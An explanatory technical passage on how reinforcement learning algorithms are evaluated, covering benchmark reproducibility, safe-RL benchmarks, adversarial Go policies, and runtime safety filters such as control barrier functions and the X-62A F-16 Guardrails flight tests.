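Few of these theorems cover a large neural network trained with PPO or a similar algorithm, so most of what researchers know about such networks comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with a common scoring rule. In HalfCheetah, one of the most popular tasks, a two-legged body earns reward for running forwards. Failures do no damage, because the simulator resets after each one. A researcher tries many settings of an algorithm (its *hyperparameters*), such as network size, and keeps the best. The researcher then repeats the training with a few random seeds, numbers that determine the network's initial weights and the chance events during learning, and publishes the mean score.

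Each of these steps can change the result, and from 2017 onwards several teams measured by how much.

### Seeds, settings and code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far each update can move the policy. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave $p=0.0016$. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the most lopsided split will nearly always look significant, so the test doesn't measure how often such a difference arises by chance. It does show how easily someone could publish an improvement that isn't there. According to *How Many Random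 Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep RL papers that Henderson's team reviewed had used more than five seeds.

The choice of code made an even larger difference. With the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. PPO scored 2,201 with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. DDPG, which learns a Q-function and a deterministic policy, scored 5,037 on HalfCheetah to TRPO's 1,255, but 1,582 on a walking task to TRPO's 3,072.

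*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) later reported more than 250,000 experiments on such choices. It also cites a finding that small code-level improvements, rather than the algorithm's main idea, account for most of the performance difference between PPO and TRPO. So even a real improvement on a benchmark may not come from the part of the algorithm that the theory describes.

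A high score doesn't always mean the robot has learned the task. In a swimming task, Henderson and colleagues found that a policy could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. In a walking task, a simulated humanoid earns 5 points for every time step on which it hasn't fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Earlier studies of this task had set the threshold for success at 2,500 and 5,280.

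### Random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, asked how simple a method could be and still do well on these tasks. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the list of state measurements by a matrix $M$ to get the action, like the controller $K$ in the linear quadratic regulator. To improve $M$, the computer draws random directions $\delta_k$ and tries a small step $\nu$ forwards and backwards along each. It then moves $M$ towards whichever side earned more:

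$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\bigl[r(M+\nu\delta_k)-r(M-\nu\delta_k)\bigr]\,\delta_k$$

Here $r$ is the total reward of one run, $\alpha$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of directions used and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Scaling by $\sigma_R$ keeps the steps from growing with the rewards. The table gives the number of episodes needed to reach a set score, averaged over three seeds.

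| Task | Score to reach | Random search | TRPO with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | Never reached it |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 73,500 |

The comparison slightly favors random search, since it uses the results of its best version and best settings for each task. On HalfCheetah, random search still scored only 5,024, while soft actor-critic, a newer deep RL algorithm, scored about 11,500 after ten million steps. But on the humanoid, supposedly among the hardest of these tasks, random search found linear policies that scored over 11,500, the highest reward in the literature at the time. Since a linear policy is just a single matrix, success on these tasks is weak evidence that an algorithm can handle problems that need a neural network.

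Mania and colleagues' method needed at most one-fifteenth of the computation of its fastest rival, so they could test it on 100 random seeds per task. It succeeded on about 70% of seeds in most tasks, but on only 20% in Walker2d. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. If a method succeeds on 20% of seeds, a researcher who tries three has a 49% chance of seeing at least one success, and could report a method that usually fails as one that works. Henderson and colleagues noted that it was not uncommon for papers to report only their best few runs.

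### Rankings from a handful of runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested whether averaging over many games cancels the noise between training runs. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which the algorithm gets only two to three hours of play per game, and trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew small random sets of these runs to see what a paper with only three or five runs might have reported.

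Researchers usually summarized results by the median score over the games, on a scale where random play earns 0 and a human tester earns 1. The median was a poor summary because an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. It was also biased when calculated from only a few runs. For one algorithm, SPR, using five runs instead of 100 raised the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed closer to 50 to 100 than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought would be enough.

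A change in scoring also made one algorithm, CURL, look like an improvement on an older one, DER. CURL's published result was the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published result.

They recommended three changes that work even with three to ten runs. The first is to report a range instead of a single number. To calculate it with the *bootstrap*, a computer repeatedly draws runs with replacement from those available for each game, recalculates the summary each time, and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. The second is to replace the median with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all runs. The third is to plot the whole distribution of scores.

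Some of this has become normal practice. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", recommends bootstrap intervals and warns that comparing many algorithms on many tasks will produce some false winners unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons. Faster simulators have made it easier to run more seeds, but five are still common, including in some of the safety results below.

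For safety, the third recommendation matters more than the second. The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of runs, where a dangerous policy would be. An interval for the mean doesn't help much either, because it describes a training method's average result, and a vehicle runs one particular network.

### What a benchmark is for

Better statistics make it clearer which algorithm scored higher on a benchmark. Two recent papers ask what that tells us about anything else.

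*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) argues that researchers describe their algorithms as solving an MDP but test them on software that doesn't match the description. Its example is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games used in much of deep RL research. A single video frame isn't a full MDP state, since it can't show which way a ball is moving. Standard code therefore repeats each action for four frames and gives the network the last four observations. In Castro's experiments, changing either number greatly affected DQN's scores.

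Other gaps are easy to miss. Most code clips every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so the algorithm treats rewards of 1 and 1,000 the same. Algorithms maximise a discounted total, but papers report an undiscounted one. In some games the player has several lives. By default, two popular software packages end the episode when a life is lost and two don't, which can have a large effect on the score. Castro also compared DQN with a successor, Rainbow, on several subsets of the games, and the choice of subset could dramatically change the ranking.

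Castro recommends stating exactly which MDP the software implements, tuning on one set of games and testing on another, and analysing results game by game. The last recommendation seems to conflict with a paper he co-wrote with Agarwal and others, much of which is about better ways to summarise many games in one number. The two are compatible if the summary is used only to check whether a difference is real, and the separate games are used to find out why. For safety, the game-by-game view is more useful, because engineers need to know where a policy fails.

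Castro wants to keep benchmarks and makes a good case for the Atari games. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so RL researchers couldn't shape them to suit their algorithms. The games are varied, and reviewers know them well enough to notice odd results. Researchers have also extended them with randomly repeated actions, partly hidden screens, continuous controls and multiple players. Nobody could have found the errors that Henderson or Agarwal reported without a shared, cheap test that anyone can repeat, and experiments on real robots are rarely repeated 100 times.

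*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) argues that researchers use simulators for two purposes that call for different experimental methods. Some want the best policy for a particular simulator, for instance to find a strong Go player or a new way to multiply matrices. They can fairly run many copies of the simulator at once, restart from any state, throw away failed attempts and keep the best policy found. Others use the simulator as a stand-in for a machine that must learn while it works, such as a controller for a water treatment plant. They can't fairly use those methods, because there is only one plant and mistakes made during learning have real consequences.

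Papers often don't say which of these they are doing. PQN, a recent algorithm known for its speed, learns from up to 1,024 copies of a simulator. When Vandergrift and colleagues cut it from 128 copies to one on a small video game, it became much slower. When they kept the number of updates the same, its performance also fell until they adjusted its settings. Confusion also hurts the first group. On a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, PPO learned a better policy when the simulator regularly restarted it from random states. PPO code rarely includes this option.

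Hyperparameter tuning is a subtler problem. Rainbow has 25 hyperparameters, and the usual way to set them is to train many times and discard all but the best run. In a real water treatment plant, the discarded runs would have meant months of poorly treated water. Papers also tend to report the policy's performance with learning and exploration paused. In two experiments, this gave higher scores than the policy had earned while learning, though the gap was not large.

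How much this matters for vehicles depends on where they learn. Vandergrift and colleagues treat training a policy in a simulator and then moving it to a real machine as a separate, third use. Parallel copies and free resets are legitimate there, and Gigaflow relied on them. But a benchmark score is almost worthless as evidence for safe exploration if the researcher needed thousands of crashes to find the settings.

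### Benchmarks with a cost budget

Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, added costs to this kind of test. A simulated robot senses its surroundings with a simple form of lidar and has to reach a series of goals, push a box to a target or circle an area. It incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazard or breaks another limit. Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor, maintains and extends these tasks and adds others in which walking robots must obey a speed limit.

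Both use the constrained MDP's limit on expected total cost, usually set at 25 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the robot can be in danger for 2.5% of its steps on average and still meet the limit, which would be unacceptable for a car near pedestrians.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built *GUARD* to compare algorithms more fairly and on a wider range of tasks. The benchmark adds drones, robot arms and tasks such as chasing or defending. It builds every algorithm on the same version of TRPO with the same small network, which removes the differences in code that had distorted earlier comparisons. Some of the algorithms, like the primal-dual methods, train the policy itself to respect the limits. The rest leave the policy unchanged and add a layer that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a learned model predicts to be safe.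 Zhao and colleagues note that several of the methods, including the popular combination of TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, have no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved such tasks onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. They trained seven safe RL algorithms on eight tasks, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. No algorithm was best on all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images "remains largely unsolved". They counted a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25. A policy with no violations in 128 episodes could still have a violation rate of up to 2.3% per episode, at the 95% confidence level.

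Castro's point about discounting also applies to CRAX, which defines its constraint on discounted cost but reports the undiscounted total. With $\gamma=0.99$, 25 violations have a discounted cost of about 22 if they occur in the first 25 steps of an episode, but about 0.001 if they occur in the last 25 of 1,000 steps. An algorithm could therefore comfortably satisfy the discounted constraint while using up the whole undiscounted budget.

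### Aiming for zero

A budget of zero would avoid these problems, but Gu and colleagues warn that it may lead to poor rewards. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explain one reason in *SB-TRPO*. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used algorithm, looks for the best policy close to the current one that meets the budget. If no nearby policy does, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Suppose a robot can enter a room with two buttons, one that earns a reward and one that does harm. At first it enters half the time and presses a button at random. The fastest way to reduce cost includes entering the room less often, so CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter. The robot therefore earns at most half of the best possible reward, even after it has learned which button to press.

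SB-TRPO asks for less at each step. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $J_c$ the expected cost and $c_k^*$ the lowest cost that any nearby policy achieves, the next policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\bigr)$$

With $\beta=1$ the method is essentially CPO. With $\beta=0.75$, the value in the main experiments, each update must reduce the cost by three-quarters of the possible amount and can use the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Wagner and colleagues proved that, for finite MDPs and exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest possible level and, if $\beta<1$, the reward converges to the best available at that level. The theorem doesn't cover the practical version, which estimates both gradients from sample runs.

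They compared it with ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and all budgets set to zero. These are some of the results for a wheel-less robot, called Point, that has to reach goals among the largest number of hazards:

| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
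| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 79% | 0.1 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

The safest algorithms earned negative rewards because their robots avoided hazards without doing the task. The most productive algorithm broke the safety limits in 85% of episodes. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise than most, but about a third of its episodes still contained a violation. If episodes are independent, the chance of ten in a row without a violation is about 2%. On the easier tasks, 98% to 100% of its episodes were free of violations, compared with 66% to 79% on the four hardest.

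The first four algorithms in the table all have an average cost below 25, so they would count as safe by the usual standard. SB-TRPO's average of 18 comes entirely from the 32% of episodes with a violation, whose cost averaged about 56.

These percentages are limited evidence of safety because the hazards are marked areas that do no physical damage, and because the team measured reward and cost over the last 50 episodes of training, when the policies still chose actions partly at random. A frozen policy without this randomness might do better. But no algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues suspect causes common to all the algorithms, such as rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with runtime safeguards.

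### Adding disturbances

Most benchmarks also leave out much of the irregular conditions that real machines face. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) provides six simulated tasks based on practical problems, several of them using historical data, with disturbances that arise in those applications, such as uneven water demand, random passenger arrivals and changing electricity prices. Standard algorithms did well. PPO controlled a dam over 13 simulated years with far fewer overflows than simple rules, and two basic algorithms cut waiting times for an elevator. On an electricity storage and trading task, PPO made the highest average profit over 28 episodes, but its results varied so widely that the paper calls for new algorithms with more consistent behaviour. The baselines were also fairly weak, since the four rules for the dam were to release a random amount, the middle of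 the allowed range, the maximum, or a moving average of past demand.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) takes more than sixty existing tasks and disturbs what the policy observes, the rewards it receives, the actions it sends or the physics of the simulator. The disturbances can be random or chosen by an adversary to do as much harm as possible. Its experiments found significant deficiencies in every algorithm tested, including ones designed to be robust.

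### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

An adversary can find failures that ordinary testing would almost never reach, as an experiment in Go showed. KataGo is an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used RL to train a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

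Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts learned to use it without help from a computer. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed the weakness, because nothing in self-play led KataGo to play that way.

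Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a true equilibrium policy would be safe against every opponent. KataGo's record against strong players didn't show how far it was from equilibrium. Gigaflow's low incident rate has a similar limitation, since its driver drove only among copies of itself. Most drivers aren't trying to cause a crash, so a 97% failure rate would be far too pessimistic for a road, but they can still unintentionally create situations the policy has never encountered.

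Later defences have only partly worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different type. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

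## Safeguards that check each action as the system runs

To attach a guarantee to a neural network policy that nobody has proved safe, engineers can put a *safety filter* between the policy and the controls. While the system runs, the filter checks each proposed action and changes any it can't show to be safe. The proof covers the filter and the machine, so it holds whatever the policy proposes, even before training.

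A safety filter's guarantee can apply in every state, with certainty, both during and after training, and to the policy actually in use. Few theorems about learning algorithms offer all four, but the filter's guarantee depends heavily on its model of the world.

### Keeping a way out

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. From speed $v$, with maximum braking $a$, it needs $v^2/(2a)=400/10=40$ metres to stop. The filter must intervene while the brakes can still prevent a crash, so it has to keep

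$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}\ \ge\ 0$$

where $d$ is the distance to the lorry.

The states with $h\ge0$ form a *control-invariant set*, meaning that from any state in the set, some controller can keep the system there forever. Here, full braking does this. It shortens the stopping distance exactly as fast as the car approaches the lorry, so $h$ stays constant until the car stops. The larger set of all states in which the car hasn't yet hit the lorry isn't control-invariant, because in some of them the car has too little room to stop.

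Even a small error in the model can cause a crash. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, the car travels another 2 metres before braking and needs 42 metres in total. With only 40 metres available, it hits the lorry at about 4.5 metres per second. On a road with half the grip, which the guarantee doesn't cover, the car needs 80 metres to stop. A filter still set for normal grip lets the car come within 40 metres of the lorry at full speed, and the car then hits it at 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h.

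### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a function of the state whose sign marks the safe set and whose rate of change limits the allowed actions. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use the standard condition

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $\dot h$ the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the edge of the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

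For the car, $u$ is the acceleration. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the condition becomes $u\le a\,(0.5h/v-1)$, which gives these limits at 20 metres per second:

| Distance to the lorry | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter never requires more than full braking, because $h$ already includes the stopping distance. The simpler choice $h=d$ wouldn't work because its rate of change, $-v$, doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter couldn't use the condition to determine how hard to brake. Molnar and colleagues had the same difficulty with aircraft, whose position responds to the controls only through changes in speed and direction. They compared several ways to build a barrier function that uses acceleration, pitch and roll together.

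Most filters of this kind choose the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

A computer can solve this quickly at every step if the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Molnar and colleagues did not include limits on command strength. They acknowledge that capping the commands afterwards, or relaxing the safety condition when no achievable command satisfies it, loses the formal guarantee. In their simulations, they tuned the controllers to keep the commands within reasonable bounds.

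### Shields and reachable sets

The car's barrier function took one line of algebra, but for most machines, finding a control-invariant set is the hard part. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 47 works that combine RL with hard guarantees during both training and use, and compared their methods for deciding which actions are safe.

A *discrete shield* suits systems with a finite number of states. An engineer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "after stopping at the line, do not enter until the junction is clear". Software combines the rules with a model of the environment and works backwards to find the safe actions, as a planner does for state-wise constraints. The shield blocks all other actions as the system runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, which a single distance can't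 express. But according to Krasowski and colleagues, the work of building a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, and even a coarse description of two cars at a junction has 64 million states.

*Reachability analysis* handles continuous quantities by calculating every state the machine might reach, given the ranges within which uncertain quantities may lie. Suppose a car brakes at between 4 and 5 metres per second squared, and its distance sensor may be wrong by 1 metre. From 20 metres per second the car stops after 40 to 50 metres, so the filter must begin full braking while the sensor shows at least 51 metres. Set-based methods calculate how such ranges change over time for all state variables at once, and enclose the reachable states in simple shapes. These shapes are usually somewhat too large, so the filter may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one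 as long as the ranges are right. The computation generally grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability aims to find the largest possible safe set. It treats the disturbance as an opponent in a zero-sum game and calculates the states from which the controller can always keep the system safe. The usual method covers the state space with a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables.

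### Replacing, projecting and masking

Once a filter has identified the safe actions, it needs a rule for handling unsafe proposals. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20 metres per second. Accelerations between −5 and −2.5 m/s² are safe, but the policy proposes +1. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, such as full braking or a random choice from the safe range. *Action projection* substitutes the nearest safe action, −2.5. *Action masking* restricts the policy to the safe range before it chooses.

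Krasowski and colleagues compared all three approaches in simulations of balancing a pendulum upright and holding a small drone steady in gusts. The drone moved only in a vertical plane and had six state variables. They used five RL algorithms with ten random seeds each, and all three approaches relied on the same control-invariant set. The filtered learners never left the safe set, while the unfiltered ones sometimes did even after training had converged.

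On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection, a popular method, was disappointing. It repeatedly moved the drone to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remained for the next step, and small rounding errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. Masking works well with a few discrete actions. For continuous actions, the team's version could represent only a box centred in the full range of actions, which rules out many safe choices.

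The absence of violations confirms that the filters worked as the theorem guarantees. It doesn't test the model, because the simulated gusts came from the same bounded range assumed in the filters' design. The ranking of the three approaches comes from two small stabilisation tasks and may not carry over to driving.

### Training with the filter on

Safe exploration requires outside knowledge, which the model supplies, so filtering actions during training makes exploration safe if the model is correct. Filtering also leaves the learner fewer actions to try. In the benchmark, filtered learners earned more reward at the start and converged about as quickly as unfiltered ones, or faster.

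But the filter also changes the training data. If the policy proposes accelerating towards a lorry and the filter brakes instead, the learner must credit the result to one of the two actions. If it credits accelerating, the policy learns that this is harmless, because the filter always prevents the crash. Crediting the braking is accurate, but PPO is designed for data from the current policy, which might almost never have braked there.

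Krasowski and colleagues had the best results when they credited the proposal but subtracted a penalty whenever the filter intervened. This raised the reward and reduced interventions for both replacement and projection. The lorry example suggests why a penalty helps with projection. At 60 metres, proposals of 0 and +3 both become −2.5 and receive the same reward, so without a penalty, training does not push the policy towards the safe range.

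A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated drone to follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, although the drone had to stay below 3 metres. With the filter on during training and testing, the drone stayed below the limit in every episode. When they removed the filter after training, the drone exceeded the limit in every episode. When they added the filter only after training, the drone stayed below the limit in every episode, but its tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than with the filter on throughout.

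Training with the filter can improve performance a great deal, but the resulting policy may be unsafe without it. An engineer who later changes or switches off the filter can't assume that the policy has learned to respect the limit.

### Flight tests on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for research on autonomous flight. To their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their model of the aircraft has eight state variables, too many for a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, so they used a backup manoeuvre to define the safe set.

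The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the turn immediately. It then calculates

$$h_I(x)=\min\Bigl\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\bigl(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\bigr),\ \ h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T,x)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

where $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state $\theta$ seconds into the turn, $h$ is the safety margin, and $h_b$ is nonnegative if the aircraft ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. If $h_I\ge0$, the aircraft can complete the turn without breaking a limit. These states form a control-invariant set, and the computer only ever has to check the one the aircraft is in.

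Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how early the filter intervenes. When $\beta h_I=3$, the backup has a weight of 5%, so the pilot hardly notices it. The weight rises to 37% at $\beta h_I=1$ and 100% at the edge of the safe set. The proof relies on the fact that the backup, acting alone at the edge, keeps the aircraft in the set. Guardrails doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. The team had already used the method to stop a small drone flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual fence.

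They completed 14 test points over five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot on board supplied the commands and tried to break the limits.

The first tests limited the load factor, the g-force on the pilot, to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more, Guardrails kept its own command within the limits. The aircraft overshot that command, though, and the measured load factor briefly exceeded the limits by a fraction of a g. The team had capped the command for this limit without using an invariant set, because they assumed the aircraft would approach the commanded value without overshooting.

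The next test set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot kept some control throughout, since $\lambda$ never reached 1. However, Guardrails began to intervene quite far above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot kept trying to descend. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this motion by giving the backup more weight near the limit, but they preferred to leave the pilot more authority.

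To test the geofence, a virtual wall in the air, the pilot flew straight at it. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but with $\lambda$ close to 1 these commands had little effect.

Later tests involved more than one limit at a time. In one, the pilot approached the fence while descending towards the floor, and Guardrails turned the aircraft and pulled it up at the same time. In another, the pilot flew away from the fence, regained control, then rolled hard back towards it with the nose down. When the pilot pulled up at the altitude floor, Guardrails allowed the climb but capped the commanded load at 4 g. In the longest test, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break all three types of limit. The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor each time,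 again with slight overshoots in load factor.

The paper reports a 100% success rate, which evidently doesn't count those overshoots as failures. Fourteen independent trials of the same kind with no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, at the 95% confidence level. (Singletary is also the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety technology of this kind.) The strongest evidence is that the method worked on a real aircraft with a very simple model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. The model also leaves out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The authors suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

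The theorem applies to both human and learned commands, as long as they are reasonably regular. The tests covered only human commands, although a learned agent has flown the same aircraft in dogfights. A pilot who deliberately attacks the limits tests the filter hard, but an RL agent can practise against it millions of times in simulation. If breaking a limit earns reward, the agent may find errors in the filter's model that a pilot would miss in five flights.

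### Conditions the proof needs

A designer can protect against uncertain dynamics by assuming the worst. If the filter is always set for the slippery road, it requires 80 metres at 20 metres per second, and the car is slow on dry roads too. Measurements can narrow the range of dynamics the filter must cover, but the guarantee then depends on how good the measurements are. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious filter may leave a vehicle standing at the roadside.

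Sensing needs its own guarantee. A filter can allow for a distance error of 1 metre if someone can show that the error never exceeds that, but it can't allow for a pedestrian the sensors have missed, because its calculation contains no distance to that pedestrian.

The backup must also work whenever the filter switches to it. The X-62A's turn relies on the aircraft being upright and its controls responding normally. A car's natural backup is to stop, but stopping isn't safe on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. In those places, the backup must take the car somewhere it can safely stay.

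Better engineering of the car can't prevent every crash caused by other drivers. If another car swerves in 10 metres ahead and brakes hard, there may be no action that avoids a collision. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for *legal safety*, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. Any filter used on public roads, including the layer that checks Waymo's trajectories, needs some assumption about what other drivers may do.

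*Probabilistic shielding* needs no model, but its guarantee is weaker. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a running budget for expected future cost. A neural network, the cost critic, learns to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. If the policy's mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost until the mixture is within budget.

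This can permit better policies than a classic shield. In one small example with a cost limit of 0.5, the best policy takes a risky action half the time, while a classic shield blocks that action completely. For a vehicle, though, the designer may want it blocked. The guarantee covers only expected cost, like the budgets of a constrained MDP, and it depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic underestimates an action's danger, the shield may allow that action.

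Methods for enforcing hard limits without a known model are still at an early stage. *Provable Enforcement of Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers for Safety-Critical CPS*, a grant summary on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled machines, describes a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that aims to do this and runs from 2026 to 2028. The project starts with a single linear constraint that the controls affect directly. This is easier than the braking problem, where the controls affect distance only through speed.

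### Larger systems

Backup manoeuvres avoid the grid, but if a manoeuvre can recover the machine from only a few states, the filter is too cautious and treats all the others as dangerous. Yun and colleagues therefore also train the backup with RL. The backup receives a reward of $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, if it reaches a small set of states proven safe in $N$ steps, and nothing if it breaks a limit on the way. It thus learns to return safely and quickly.

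This learned backup doesn't need a proof, because the filter simulates it from the current state and doesn't count that state as safe if the backup would fail from there. Only the small final set and its simple linear controller need a proof in advance. A poorly trained backup makes the filter more restrictive, but not unsafe.

The drone in the loop task has ten state variables. With a hand-designed backup, the drone could recover from 60% of relevant states, and from 35.5% of those near the ceiling. The learned backup raised these shares to 84% and 69.3%. The final policy could therefore fly closer to the limit, and its typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. It was safe in all 10,000 test episodes, 1,000 for each of ten training runs. Constrained policy optimization, which has no filter, was safe in 70%.

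Each filtered decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling raised the number of conditions that the filter checks from 110 to 312, but increased the time per decision by only 32%. This is progress on handling systems with many variables. However, the guarantee requires known dynamics without random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on a physical drone.

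When several robots operate together, each one's safe set depends on where the others are going. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates coordination from safety. A learned policy regularly gives each robot a nearby target. A fixed controller steers the robot towards the target and removes the part of each command that would bring it too close to something. The gap the controller keeps includes $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is the speed at which two robots approach each other and $a$ is their combined braking. The controller uses a direct formula instead of solving an optimisation problem at every step, which cut training from over five days to eight to ten hours.

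Across six simulated tasks, between 98.6% and 99.9% of robots stayed safe for a whole run. Most of this safety came from the fixed controller, since more than 96% of robots stayed safe even without learned targets. But without those targets, the robots often got stuck. In one drone task, learned targets raised the share of drones that safely reached their goals from 43% to 94%. Guo and colleagues trained the policies with three robots and then tested them with up to 21 in the same space, and almost all of the robots still stayed safe.

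Under their theorem, no robot should ever break a limit. Guo and colleagues attribute the rare violations to three things the theorem leaves out: the simulator's discrete time steps, each robot considering only its nearest neighbours, and limited sensing. The theorem also requires that a robot moving in a plane be at no more than two of its limits at once, because the robot has only two controls. It may therefore not cover a robot with others pressing in on three sides.

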